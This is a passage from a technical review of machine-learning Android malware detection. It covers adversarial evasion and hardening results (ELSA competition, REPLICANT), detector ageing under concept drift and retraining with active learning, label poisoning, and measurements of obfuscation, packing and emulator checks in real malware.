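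- **Feature-space attack.** The attack changes up to 100 features in each malicious app's vector, and the entry that still detects the most malware wins.
- **Problem-space attack.** The attack changes the APK itself, without knowledge of the model or its features.
- **Drift.** Nobody alters the apps. The entry with the best average score over four successive test sets wins.

According to ELSA, entrants could use only static features and had to train on a supplied set of 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019. The test apps dated from January 2020 to June 2022. The two attack tracks used 5,000 harmless and 1,250 malicious test apps, and a detector could wrongly flag at most 50 (1%) of the harmless ones. ELSA labelled an app malicious if at least ten VirusTotal engines flagged it and harmless if none did. It discarded apps flagged by one to nine engines.

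Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues, who designed the winning entry, DeepTrust, published the results as percentages. The table converts the attack results into numbers of apps.

| Detector | False alarms (of 5,000) | Malware caught, no attack (of 1,250) | 25 features altered | 100 features altered | Problem-space attack | Drift score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 49 | 979 | 541 | 249 | 971 (unofficial) | 0.782 |
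| Sec-SVM | 22 | 942 | 187 | 68 | 146 | 0.771 |
| SVM-CB | 41 | 942 | 52 | 29 | 61 | 0.760 |
| C-PCT | 20 | 745 | 57 | 3 | 448 | 0.616 |
| Drebin | 18 | 966 | 6 | 0 | 47 | 0.793 |

SVM-CB is a linear detector that limits the weights of features whose usefulness changes over time. C-PCT is a neural network trained in stages on newer data, with the aim of preserving its earlier correct verdicts.

With 100 features altered, the detection rate of DeepTrust, the winner, fell from 78.3% to 19.9%. Of the 979 apps it had previously detected, 730 now evaded it, an attack success rate of about 75%. DeepTrust still caught nearly four times as much altered malware as the runner-up, Sec-SVM. Drebin's detection rate fell from 77.3% to zero, and altering just 25 features was enough for all but 6 of the 966 apps it had previously detected to evade it.

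The detectors ran at different false positive rates. DeepTrust came close to the limit on false alarms, while Drebin and Sec-SVM raised less than half the number allowed and could have lowered their thresholds to catch more malware. That would probably not have closed the gap with DeepTrust, since SVM-CB raised 41 false alarms and detected only 29 altered apps.

DeepTrust also had few rivals. Every rival in the table except Drebin was designed at least partly by the competition's organisers (Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues, who wrote *Robust Android Malware Detection Competition*). Sec-SVM was the only rival designed to resist evasion attacks. DeepTrust's first place is therefore good evidence that it beats Sec-SVM under this attack, but weaker evidence of how it compares with other hardened detectors.

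### How DeepTrust combines dissimilar models

DeepTrust contains two neural networks that have the same layout but were trained differently. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues trained the strong network on vectors with up to 100 altered features. They also softened its labels by averaging each true label (1 for malicious, 0 for harmless) with another model's estimate, which discourages overconfident verdicts. The weak network had ordinary labels and milder adversarial training, with up to 75 altered features and fewer repetitions. It catches less of the altered malware than the strong network does but raises fewer false alarms.

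For each app, DeepTrust then proceeds as follows:

1. If the strong network's score is at least 0.78, DeepTrust flags the app.
2. Otherwise, it flags the app if the weak network's score is at least 0.5.
3. If the weak network's score is lower, a separate check, trained on how that network represents harmless apps, determines whether the verdict of harmless stands.
4. If it does not stand, the strong network's score decides after all, now with a threshold of 0.5.

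Many detectors combine several models by averaging their scores. An attacker who can see the average can lower it gradually, and a very low score from one model can outweigh a high score from another. In DeepTrust, a low score from one network cannot cancel a high score from the other. The attacker may also see a score from a different network after each change, which makes it harder to tell whether the change helped. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues argue that the arrangement works best when the models represent apps differently, because a disguise that fools one is then less likely to fool the other.

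The competition data give this some support. With 100 features altered, DeepTrust caught 249 malicious apps and the strong network alone caught 155. DeepTrust also raised fewer false alarms, 49 against 85. With 25 features altered, the strong network caught more malicious apps, 588 against 541. In a separate experiment with 25 alterations, a sequence of two dissimilar networks caught 501 apps, and the average of the same two networks caught 266. But the sequence had a false positive rate of 1.7%, compared with 0.5% for the average, so some of that difference arises because the sequence flags apps more readily in general. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues acknowledge that the dissimilarity was a by-product of training and that they did not measure or optimise it directly.

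They also prepared for this kind of test by simulating feature-space attacks when they chose the training settings. The simulated attacks altered 25, 50 and 100 features, the same sizes as in the competition. This was sensible, and the rules allowed it. ELSA's rules describe an attacker who knows the model itself, but according to Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues the supplied attack used only the features and the detector's scores. An attacker who knew the sequence could attack both networks at once, so 249 may be too high for a well-informed attacker.

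### Why the three rankings differ

Under the problem-space attack, DeepTrust detected 971 of the 1,250 malicious apps (77.7%), eight fewer than with no attack. DeepTrust was an unofficial entry that Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues evaluated themselves. The best official entry, C-PCT, detected 448.

The problem-space attack was fairly strong, since Drebin detected only 47 apps under it. But the attacker did not know DeepTrust's features, and could make only changes that still let the software rebuild the app. It could use the detector's score as a guide, but DeepTrust's score was probably a poor guide. The feature-space attacker knew the features and could edit the vector directly, within rules about which features could only be added. DeepTrust's results of 971 and 249 therefore differ mostly because the attackers differed. C-PCT also did far better in the problem-space track than in the feature-space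 track, where it detected only 3 apps. Sec-SVM came second in the feature-space track but fell well behind C-PCT in the problem-space track. In these detectors, robustness to edited feature vectors is evidently only loosely related to robustness to edited apps.

In the drift track, plain Drebin came first. That track has no attacker and no limit on false alarms, and it ranks detectors by the F1 score, which combines the detection rate *D* with the share of alarms that are right, *P*:

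F1 = 2*DP* / (*D* + *P*)

Nine in ten of the test apps were harmless, so false alarms count heavily. The results on unaltered apps from the attack tracks show the effect. With that mix of apps, DeepTrust's detection rate of 78.3% and false positive rate of 0.98% give an F1 of 0.84. Drebin's 77.3% and 0.36% give 0.86. DeepTrust detects slightly more malware, but its extra false alarms cost it more than it gains. The official scores were 0.782 and 0.793, close enough that the order could easily change with another set of apps. (SVM-CB, which its designers built to withstand drift, finished below both.)

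The drift track is also the only one whose malware came unaltered from real criminals. If many of those criminals had disguised their apps the way the competition's attacks did, Drebin should have done much worse than DeepTrust, but it did not. This is only weak evidence about criminals' habits, because the test excluded malware flagged by fewer than ten antivirus engines.

### Hardening detectors with REPLICANT

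McFadden and colleagues also used REPLICANT, the attack that beat ordinary detectors in 78.8% of cases, to generate training examples. They gave it full access to the detector and its confidence scores, because defenders have full access to their own models. In each of 15 hardening rounds, they trained a new attacker against the current detector, collected every successful disguise it found during training, added these to the detector's data and retrained the detector. Bostani and colleagues would call this adversarial retraining, a simpler relative of the min-max method, since the altered examples go into an ordinary training set.

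The attacker stopped producing new disguises after about five rounds if its training stayed the same length, so McFadden and colleagues doubled the training length every five rounds. For comparison, they also hardened the same seven detectors with the attack of Pierazzi and colleagues, then tested each version against both attacks. The test malware came from the two years after the detectors' training data.

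| Attack used for hardening | Success of REPLICANT afterwards | Success of Pierazzi and colleagues' attack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| Pierazzi and colleagues | 62.4% | 35.6% |

After hardening with REPLICANT, the average success rates of REPLICANT and the attack of Pierazzi and colleagues were both below 17%, although the detectors had not been trained on the second attack. Hardening with that attack protected much less, even against the attack itself. McFadden and colleagues attribute the difference to REPLICANT's greater variety. The attack of Pierazzi and colleagues always picks whatever helps most at each step, so it keeps reusing a small group of code fragments, while REPLICANT tries many combinations as it learns.

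Some results differ greatly from the averages. The attack of Pierazzi and colleagues still succeeded in 51.2% of cases against HCC, the detector that places similar apps close together, after hardening with REPLICANT. Hardening the linear detector with that same attack gave no improvement, and the attack still succeeded 100% of the time. With REPLICANT's more varied examples, the success rate was about 10%, so a linear model can learn from altered malware if the examples are varied enough.

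Hardened detectors initially performed worse on ordinary apps. In the first month of testing, the average F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 80.4 to 74.8 after hardening with REPLICANT and to 77.3 with the other attack. Sec-SVM dropped from 78.7 to 60.8, which would be hard to accept in a working product, while DeepDrebin barely changed. Over three years without further training, the hardened detectors did slightly better than the originals, averaging 29.5 against 26.7, though both scores are poor.

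### What happens when the detector is updated

Scores that low after three years mean that a working detector needs regular updates. McFadden and colleagues used active learning, in which experts label a small number of new apps for retraining. Each month they selected the 400 apps about which the detector was least certain. They then tested whether hardening lasts through repeated retraining. In the table, "full access" and "verdicts only" describe what the attacker could use while learning.

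| Detector | Average F1 over three years | Attack success, full access | Attack success, verdicts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, never updated | 26.7 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Active learning | 49.8 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Adversarial training, never updated | 29.5 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial training, then active learning | 47.9 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Active learning with altered examples at each update | 49.0 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

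Active learning alone restored much of the accuracy but did almost nothing against the attack. When McFadden and colleagues applied it to a hardened detector, attack success rose from nearly zero to about 20%. The new apps were all unaltered, so each update presumably trained the detector again to treat ordinary code as a sign of a harmless app. They fixed this by running one round of hardening on each month's new malware and including the altered versions in the update. This kept attack success below 1% and lowered F1 by less than one point.

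These near-zero rates are optimistic, because the attackers in this experiment learned their strategy once and never changed it. In the earlier test, a REPLICANT attacker with full access evaded the same kind of hardened detector in 9.9% of cases. The monthly remedy preserves protection against a familiar attacker, but McFadden and colleagues did not test it against one who adapts each month.

### Modifications the defender has not seen

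In all the hardening experiments so far, attacker and defender drew on the same stock of code fragments. To remove the advantage this gave the defender, McFadden and colleagues hardened the detectors with only half of the stock. When the attacker had the same half, REPLICANT succeeded 8.7% of the time. They then gave the attacker the remaining fragments in steps of a tenth of the full stock. Once the attacker had all of them, REPLICANT succeeded 91.3% of the time. Against detectors hardened with the attack of Pierazzi and colleagues, its success rate rose from 49.5% to 96.1%.

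The new fragments were ordinary code from harmless apps, like those the detectors had trained on, so the technique was the same. The detectors had apparently learned to discount particular additions, but not to discount added ordinary code in general when judging the malicious code beside it.

The min-max formula allows this failure because training reduces the largest loss only over Δ(*x*), the set of changes that the defender supplies. If the attacker's real set is larger, the largest loss over it is at least as high and may be much higher, and nothing in the training limits the difference. A low attack success rate after adversarial training therefore shows protection only against a known set of changes. With varied examples, that protection can extend to a different attack that uses the same changes. The experiments give no comparable assurance against new changes, and the rise from 8.7%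 to 91.3% is strong evidence that the protection can largely disappear.

DeepTrust has not faced this test, since the competition fixed its attacks in advance. It fell from 979 to 249 apps even though its designers had trained it for alterations of that size.

McFadden and colleagues conclude that adversarial training must adapt continually, just as detectors need new data to keep up with drift. This is harder than ordinary retraining, for which a company can collect new apps every month. To harden a detector against a new modification, the company must first find malware that uses it, and the existing detector may well have classified that malware as harmless.

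## Datasets spanning many years: how detectors age and what retraining recovers

A company can retrain a detector against drift with only a supply of new apps and someone to label them. Researchers have measured how badly detectors do without retraining, and how much performance retraining recovers, on collections of apps that span up to 13 years. The results depend on how the experimenter arranges the apps in time, and many early experiments arranged them incorrectly.

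### Training on the future

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured how much a random split, like the one in the original Drebin experiment, inflates a detector's score. They used 129,728 apps from AndroZoo, a large public collection, dated January 2014 to December 2016. About 10% were malicious. When they divided the apps at random into ten parts and tested Drebin on each part after training it on the other nine, its F1 score was 0.91. When they trained it on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from 2015 and 2016, the score was 0.58. On the same two tests, MaMaDroid, which models which groups of functions an app calls, fell from 0.83 to 0.32.

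Malware comes in families of closely related apps. A random split is likely to put at least one member of each family into the training set, so the detector has already seen a relative of almost everything in the test. A detector in use has to deal with families that did not exist when it was trained. Even testing on apps older than the training set is easier than testing on newer ones. Drebin scored 0.76 when tested on older apps.

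The mix of malicious and harmless apps can inflate a score as much as dates in the wrong order can. With the dates in the right order and 90% malware in training, MaMaDroid scored 0.30 when 10% of the test apps were malicious and 0.96 when 90% were, because there were fewer harmless apps to flag wrongly.

Pendlebury and colleagues therefore proposed three rules. Every training app must be older than every test app. The malicious and harmless apps in a test must come from the same period, or the detector may learn to tell old apps from new ones. And the share of malware in the test must match the real share, which they took to be about 10% after finding estimates between 6% and 18.8%.

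### Area under time

A detector that ages has a different score every month, which makes two detectors hard to compare. Pendlebury and colleagues summarise the whole curve in one number, the area under time:

AUT(*f*, *N*) = 1/(*N* − 1) × Σ [*f*(*x*ₖ) + *f*(*x*ₖ₊₁)] / 2, for *k* from 1 to *N* − 1

Here *f* is any measure of performance, usually F1, *f*(*x*ₖ) is its value in the *k*th test period, and *N* is the number of periods. The formula averages each pair of neighbouring months, then averages the results. A detector that stays perfect scores 1. Take two invented detectors over four months:

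| Detector | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | AUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.675 |

For A, the averages of neighbouring scores are 0.80, 0.65 and 0.50, so its AUT is their mean, 0.65. B has the higher AUT, but A is clearly better at first, so an operator who retrains every month should prefer A.

The real test gave a similar result. Over 24 months, a neural network using Drebin's features had a higher AUT than Drebin (0.64 against 0.58), although Drebin was ahead for the first few months. MaMaDroid had an AUT of only 0.32, partly because it flagged too few apps as malicious. Training it on equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps raised its AUT to 0.53 and reduced the number of malicious apps it missed from 5,689 to 2,689, but increased its false alarms from 274 to 4,160.

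### Detectors from 2013 and 2014, tested up to 2025

*McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of test to 858,859 apps from 2013 to 2025, leaving out 2015 because AndroZoo has too few usable apps from that year. It describes each app in three ways: by static features like Drebin's, by records from dynamic analysis, and by a graph of which functions call which. All detectors learned only from 2013 apps. The table gives F1 scores for LightGBM, which combines many decision trees.

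| What the detector reads | 2014 | 2016–2017 | 2018–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static features | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Dynamic analysis | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Function-call graph | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Best combination | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.48 |

Most of the loss comes within three or four years. After that, scores vary widely from year to year, and a few detectors do better on the later period than on the earlier one, so age alone doesn't determine how well a detector works. Dynamic analysis aged no better than static features, which is disappointing because one might expect behaviour to change less than code. Combining the three descriptions helped in the long run, although Kamol and colleagues report only the best of several combinations for each period, which somewhat inflates that row's scores.

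The old detectors could still partly distinguish malicious apps from harmless ones. Kamol and colleagues also report the chance that a randomly chosen malicious app gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. For the detector with static features, this was 98% in 2014 and still 84% in the years from 2018. The F1 score fell much further, probably in part because the boundary between malicious and harmless had been set on apps from 2013. Moving the boundary is easier than building a new model, but it still requires recent labelled apps.

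Using a collection of 308,637 harmless and 48,707 malicious apps, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TIF*, trained detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them month by month until June 2025. A neural network using Drebin's features had an AUT of 0.86 in 2015, 0.75 in 2017, 0.70 in 2020 and 0.62 in 2025. The early results matter more in practice, because nobody would run an unchanged detector for twelve years.

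This decline looks much gentler than McNdroid's, but the scoring may explain some of the difference. Zheng and colleagues use a version of F1 that averages the scores for malware and harmless apps, and the score for harmless apps is usually high when most apps are harmless. The two studies also use different datasets. *Breaking Out from the Tesseract* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) compared two widely used Android datasets that cover the same period and follow the accepted rules, and found strikingly different results for the same kinds of detector. A decay curve therefore depends on both the detector and the dataset, and the exact rate at which Android malware as a whole makes detectors obsolete is unknown.

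TIF, the method that Zheng and colleagues propose, tries to slow the decline without any new data. They had noticed that the features which best separated malware from harmless apps in 2014 went on doing so for years, yet detectors got worse, apparently because they also relied on less stable features. TIF splits the training apps by month and looks for the model that solves

min over *f* of Σₑ *R*ₑ(*f*) + *λ* × penalty

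where *R*ₑ(*f*) is the average loss on the apps of month *e*, and *λ* sets how much the penalty counts. For each month, the penalty measures how much the loss would change if one rescaled the detector's outputs for that month alone. A large value suggests that the detector relies on something that works differently in that month than in others. Ordinary training has only the loss and pools all the months, so a feature that was very useful for half a year can end up with a large influence.

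With TIF, the network's AUT rose from 0.86 to 0.93 in 2015 and from 0.62 to 0.65 in 2025. The gain is useful in the first year or two and small after that, which makes sense because one year of training data can reveal only features that were already unstable within that year.

### What changes over the years

A detector can lose accuracy because new malware families appear, because old families change, because harmless apps change, or because a new version of Android alters all of them at once. Chow, Kan and colleagues (2023), in *Drift Forensics of Malware Classifiers*, tried to separate some of these causes. They trained a linear detector like Drebin on six months of apps and tested it on the rest of a collection that runs from 2014 to 2018. For each test month they also trained two more detectors, adding half of that month's apps to the training data for one and only the malicious apps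 from that half for the other. These two detectors performed almost the same, so adding the new harmless apps made little difference.

The original detector did much worse than the informed ones in certain months, and two families accounted for most of the malware it missed. Dnotua was new and absent from the training data. When Chow and colleagues added samples of it, detection improved greatly over the following years. Airpush was in the training data but had changed. A detector trained only on early Airpush apps caught 51% of the later ones. In the same test on Revmob, which kept contacting the same web addresses, the detector caught all the later apps.

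These results cover only the five largest of 177 families, several of which mainly show unwanted advertising. The detector's decline over those years may therefore be weak evidence about banking malware or spyware. In the family tests, a detector trained on early Kuguo apps found 37% of later Kuguo apps, but one trained on a different family, Dowgin, found 94% of them. Kuguo may have changed less than the 37% figure suggests, and the early samples may have represented the family poorly.

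Zheng and colleagues compared new and old families in a second way, by testing the network separately on malware from families it knew from 2014 and on malware from families it had never seen, each time in ten successive segments. Its AUT fell from 0.91 to 0.71 on known families and from 0.90 to 0.66 on new ones. New families are harder to detect, but most of the decline would have happened without them. Some of the decline may come from more false alarms on harmless apps.

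Kamol and colleagues found that harmless apps have changed more than malware since 2013, while Chow and colleagues found in 2023 that harmless apps hardly mattered to the detector's decline. These findings can both be right, because Kamol and colleagues measured how far the apps' features had moved, which need not affect a detector's verdict. The features that moved most were also in the function-call graphs, which the detector in the 2023 study did not use. Kamol and colleagues' data also cover seven more years.

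Android updates are the hardest cause to isolate because they act through all the others. Kamol and colleagues suspect that updates explain much of the change in the call graphs but did not test this. Zheng and colleagues report that after Android 8.0 restricted what apps may do in the background, a later version of the Airpush malware used a different mechanism to keep showing its notifications. That version would differ from the one a detector had been trained on, although its purpose was the same.

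### How much of the change is evasion

*Transcending Transcend* (2020) attributes drift in malware to malware authors, who keep changing their apps to get past stores, antivirus companies and users because they want to make money. The motive is real, but none of the long-run studies measures how much of the lost accuracy it explains. In their 2023 study, Chow and colleagues identified the families that the detector missed but did not establish why those families had changed. Zheng and colleagues exclude deliberate evasion from their work and call the causes of drift "largely unobservable".

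An APK does not record its author's reasons, so an analyst who did not know about Android 8.0 could mistake the Airpush change for evasion. To identify Dnotua, the informed detector relied mainly on the address of a legitimate Google tracking tool, found in 89% of Dnotua apps and 39% of harmless ones, and on a call that starts a background service. Neither looks like a disguise. The original detector seems to have missed Dnotua because its training data contained nothing like it.

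Packing is a better candidate for a response to machine-learning detectors. Zheng and colleagues ended one of their experiments in 2021 because more advanced packing after that year removes many of the static features that Drebin reads. But packing also obstructs human analysts and signatures, and developers of harmless apps use it to protect their code, so its spread doesn't show that criminals were trying to evade machine-learning detectors.

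The way researchers build these collections also hides successful evasion. In McNdroid, an app counts as harmless if no antivirus engine flags it and as malicious if at least four do, and Kamol and colleagues discard the rest. Malware that no engine detected is therefore labelled harmless, and malware that only one to three engines detected is missing. Pendlebury and colleagues used the same thresholds, which exclude about 13% of AndroZoo. Kamol and colleagues also had to drop over 40% of their roughly 1.5 million apps because at least one of the three analyses failed, and apps built to resist analysis are presumably more likely to fail.

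Evasion explains an unknown share of drift, and the collections probably understate that share. But even without evasion, new families, new Android versions and new kinds of advertising would be enough to explain much of the measured decline. Better evidence would have to include when malware families changed. If a family changed soon after detectors had learned to catch it, and not after an Android update, evasion would be the most likely reason.

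### What regular retraining recovers

The usual remedy for drift, whatever its cause, is retraining. Pendlebury and colleagues retrained Drebin and MaMaDroid every month for two years and varied how many of the new apps they labelled. They used active learning to choose these apps, starting with those the detector was least certain about.

| Apps labelled over two years | Drebin, AUT | MaMaDroid, AUT |
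|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 709 (1%) | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| 3,589 (5%) | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| 7,189 (10%) | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 17,989 (25%) | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 71,988 (all) | 0.82 | 0.68 |

The first few labels help by far the most. Labelling about 30 apps a month, or 1% of the total, gave Drebin more than half the improvement of labelling them all, and labelling more than a quarter brought no further improvement. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 apps a day by hand. At that rate, labelling 1% of the apps would take about nine working days over two years, and labelling all of them would take 900.

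Drebin did not regain the 0.91 it scored on the random split at any amount of labelling tested. The two figures are not calculated in quite the same way, but the gap suggests that the detector loses some accuracy within a month, before its next update. The extended version of *TESSERACT* (2024) likewise concludes that classifiers may not perform consistently over time even with retraining.

An operator can also set the detector to leave uncertain apps unclassified and quarantine them. This raised Drebin's AUT to 0.72, about as much as 709 labels did, but left 10,283 apps for people to inspect.

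Later work has tried to get more out of each label, usually starting from HCC, a continuous-learning method that Chen, Ding and Wagner published in 2023 and one of the detectors that REPLICANT attacked. Each month, HCC selects apps for labelling and updates its network with them. Kamol and colleagues ran it on McNdroid with 400 labelled apps a month, or five days' work at the rate above. With static features, its F1 score fell from 0.96 in 2014 to 0.87 in 2016 and 2017, and to 0.71 from 2018 on. Detectors that were never updated scored between 0.28 and 0.36 in that last period. Retraining thus roughly doubled the score, but HCC still lost a quarter of its 2014 performance.

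The results depend on the method as well as the labels. CADE, another way of adapting to drift, reached only 0.21 in the last period with the same budget, lower than the detectors just mentioned scored without updates. HCC did much worse with dynamic analysis, scoring 0.46, and gained nothing from combining all three descriptions of an app.

A detector that ages more slowly can need fewer updates, and so fewer labelled apps. Zheng and colleagues updated a detector whenever its F1 score dropped below 0.90, adding 100 labelled apps each time. Between 2015 and 2021, HCC needed 65 updates, and the same scheme with TIF needed 38. This reduction would be harder to achieve in practice, because the rule depends on the detector's true F1 score, which nobody knows without first labelling the new apps.

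All these experiments have an advantage over a real company because they can use older, more reliable antivirus verdicts. Pendlebury and colleagues chose apps old enough for their verdicts to have settled, which according to earlier research takes about a year. A company that retrains every month has to use fresh verdicts, some of which will be wrong, or pay analysts.

### Ageing, retraining and deliberate attacks

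An old detector might also be easier to fool on purpose. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) examines this on KronoDroid, a collection of apps from 2008 to 2020 with records from both emulators and real phones. The part recorded on real phones has 36,755 harmless and 41,382 malicious apps. The experimenters prepared feature-space attacks on a simple stand-in model and then transferred them to seven other detectors.

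Detectors lost more accuracy under attack as the number of years between training and testing grew. The rank correlation between the gap and the loss was between 0.56 and 0.76, where 1 would mean that they always rose together. Part of this loss is ordinary ageing, since accuracy under attack also counts apps that the detector would have misjudged anyway. In several set-ups, however, accuracy under attack fell faster than ordinary accuracy, especially for detectors with static features and old training data. REPLICANT, a stronger attack on newer apps, also succeeded more often against malware newer than the detector.

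According to the study's text, retraining on all earlier years reduces the success of attacks, but the averages in its table indicate the opposite. For static features on real phones, the attack overturned 18% of correct verdicts when detectors were trained on a single year, 24% when they were trained on all earlier years, and 28% when they were trained on the last three. These figures include verdicts on harmless apps. Retraining on all earlier years did leave slightly more verdicts correct after the attack than training on a single year (61.5% against 59.6%), but only because more had been correct to begin with. Retraining therefore makes a detector more accurate without making it harder to fool. McFadden and colleagues similarly found that active learning alone barely reduced REPLICANT's success.

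Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, tried to protect a detector designed for drift against attack. They worked with Windows malware from 2024, so the figures do not carry over to Android, but the problem is the same. Their detector, AdvDA, is trained on older labelled programs and 500 new ones each month, and learns to represent both in the same way. An attacker who knew the model fully and could edit the numbers it reads succeeded every time. When the attacker had to alter working programs and could see only the detector's score, the success rate was 13%.

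Adversarial training cut these rates to as little as 3.2% and 5.1%, but detectors trained on altered programs still failed every time against edited numbers, and training on edited numbers gave no consistent protection against altered programs. An edit of the same kind but larger than the defender had prepared for could also undo most of the benefit. Using altered programs from the new month alone about tripled the total preparation time and hardly affected ordinary detection. Adding altered versions of the older programs multiplied the time by 77 and lowered the detection rate by 32 to 44 percentage points, for a small gain in robustness. A defender who retrains for drift therefore has to choose in advance which attacks to prepare for, and repeat the preparation at each update.

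### The training labels as a second target

Retraining a detector lets attackers target its training data as well as the apps it judges, a tactic researchers call poisoning. If an attacker gets harmless apps labelled as malicious, or malicious ones as harmless, the detector may learn the mistake at its next update. *Android HIV* assumes that attackers seldom have access to training data. That assumption is less reassuring for detectors that learn from public collections and the verdicts of outside antivirus engines, because the company that trains the detector controls neither.

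Efficient retraining may increase the exposure. When 30 labels a month produce half of the possible improvement, each label, right or wrong, has a large effect. In the 2023 experiment by Chow and colleagues, adding half a month of correctly labelled apps raised the average weight of that Google tracking address from 0.7 to 41.7 among the Dnotua apps the old detector had missed. Since 39% of harmless apps also contain the address, even correct labels can push a detector towards a doubtful rule. Checking labels by hand reduces the risk, but it uses the expert time that active learning is meant to save.

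Some systems also use a separate drift detector, which looks for new apps that differ too much from the main model's training data for that model to judge them reliably. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studies attacks on these detectors. Attack success rates measured on malware classifiers can't be assumed to hold for drift detectors, which have a different purpose and use different techniques. Drift detectors can determine which apps an expert sees, so if one failed to flag new malware, nobody would select it for labelling, and the main model could go on missing it after every update.

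## Measurements of how real malware avoids detection

Long-run collections of apps show that detectors lose accuracy, but not how much of the loss comes from malware authors trying to avoid detection. Other researchers look for evasion directly by searching malicious apps from the wild for known ways of hiding. The better studies also search harmless apps.

The usual baseline is the Malware Genome collection, described in *Dissecting Android Malware* (Zhou and Jiang, 2012). It contains 1,260 malicious apps from 49 families, which appeared between August 2010 and October 2011. Attackers made 86% of the apps by adding malicious code to a legitimate app and repackaging it. Two years before Drebin appeared, the best of four phone security products detected 80% of the collection and the worst detected 20%.

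Later collections were several hundred times larger. Meng (2017), in *A Semantic-based Analysis of Android Malware for Detection, Generation, and Trend Analysis*, collected 4,267,178 apps from a range of Android stores and identified 1,004,550 of them, nearly a quarter, as malware variants. That share depends heavily on which stores are searched. Many variants are small reworkings of the same malware, so the count is higher than the number of malware programs developed separately.

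### Obfuscation and packing

Packing can weaken static detectors more than ordinary obfuscation does. Ordinary obfuscation, such as replacing meaningful names with random ones, leaves much of the code readable. Packing keeps the real code compressed or encrypted until the app runs, so a static detector may have little more than the unpacking routine to analyze. Demontis and colleagues expected ordinary obfuscation to have hardly any effect on Drebin, but thought packing might defeat static analysis completely.

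Legitimate developers also have good reasons to use obfuscation, because Android apps are fairly easy to turn back into readable code and therefore easy to copy. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on the Effects of Code Obfuscations* notes that companies developed obfuscators to protect honest developers from this. *A Large Scale Investigation of Obfuscation Use in Google Play* (2018) examined 1.7 million free apps and found that developers had obfuscated about a quarter of them. A detector that treated obfuscation as proof of malice would therefore flag a large part of the store. The type of obfuscation is more informative. *Understanding Android Obfuscation Techniques* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2018) found that harmless apps commonly used basic obfuscation but used the more advanced kinds much less often than malware did.

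The difference looks even larger for packing. *Unmasking the Veiled* (Ruggia, Nisi and colleagues, 2024) compared 20,556 malicious apps from 200 families, collected between September 2022 and April 2023, with 21,154 of the most popular free apps in Google Play. It found known packers in 11.4% of the malware and in none of the harmless apps.

An app can be packed without being malicious. Two of the most common packers in the malware are named after Tencent and Baidu, large Chinese technology companies, and Chinese developers mostly publish outside Google Play. A comparison with harmless apps from Chinese stores might look quite different. The packer-detection software also recognises only known packers, so it would miss home-made ones. Because the malware was spread evenly over the 200 families, a rare family counts as much as a common one. The 11.4% is therefore a poor estimate of how much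 of the malware in circulation is packed. Still, nearly nine in ten of these malicious apps had no recognisable packer, which leaves static detectors plenty of code to analyse.

### Checks for an observer

Malware can also check whether it is being analysed. This weakens dynamic analysis, which usually runs apps in an emulator (a program that imitates a phone) and records what they do. If an app detects the emulator and does nothing malicious while running there, the recording contains nothing malicious.

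To measure this, Ruggia, Nisi and colleagues built an analysis system that returns false information when an app checks its surroundings, so that the emulator looks like a real phone. They distinguish direct checks, which return information that can reveal an analysis environment by itself, from indirect checks, which also have other uses. About 90% of both malicious and harmless apps made indirect checks. The table shows some results for direct checks.

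| | Malware | Harmless apps |
|---|---|---|
| Makes at least one direct check | 68.5% | 90.8% |
| Average number of different direct checks | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| Reads system details that can expose an emulator | 44.1% | 19.8% |
| Checks where it was installed from | 43.3% | 88.7% |
| Looks for a sign that the owner has unlocked full control of the phone | 18.3% | 56.1% |

Harmless apps run more checks than malware does, but mostly for other things. A bank may not want its app to run on an unlocked phone, and a game company may want to know whether its game came from the official store. Malware is more likely to check whether it is running in an emulator.

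Some of the harmless apps' checks may not be defensive. One of the most common checks, present in 76.3% of these apps, came largely from advertising and analytics libraries that collect as much information as they can. The 90.8% figure therefore overstates how many developers set out to protect their apps.

Ruggia, Nisi and colleagues ran every app twice with the same simulated taps, once in a disguised emulator and once in an undisguised one. In the undisguised emulator, 14% of malicious apps and 4% of harmless ones stopped before doing much. (In one place the paper gives the 14% as a share of evasive malware only.) Stopping early is three and a half times as common in malware as in harmless apps, but it is weak evidence that any single app is malicious. If one app in a thousand is malicious, only about one in 290 of the apps that stop early would be malicious.

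The 14% probably understates what an ordinary emulator misses, since an app can keep running without doing anything harmful. Evasive malware used more sensitive functions, such as recording sound and video, when it seemed to be on a real phone. But the disguise works only against checks that researchers have already documented. One malicious app used Google's service for confirming that a device is genuine, and Ruggia, Nisi and colleagues know of no complete way to fool that service.

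Packed malware was less likely than unpacked malware to check its environment (about 82% against 89%), and it made fewer checks on average. Research on Windows also suggests limited effort at evasion. *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques* (2021) analysed 180,000 programs, including some harmless ones. In its samples from successive years, only 41% of the malware used more than one technique against dynamic analysis. Malware from targeted attacks was no better protected than the rest, though this may not hold for Android spyware.

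### Code that appears only after installation

Some malware, including droppers, loads its harmful code only after installation. This weakens any review before installation, because the code is either missing from the package or unreadable.

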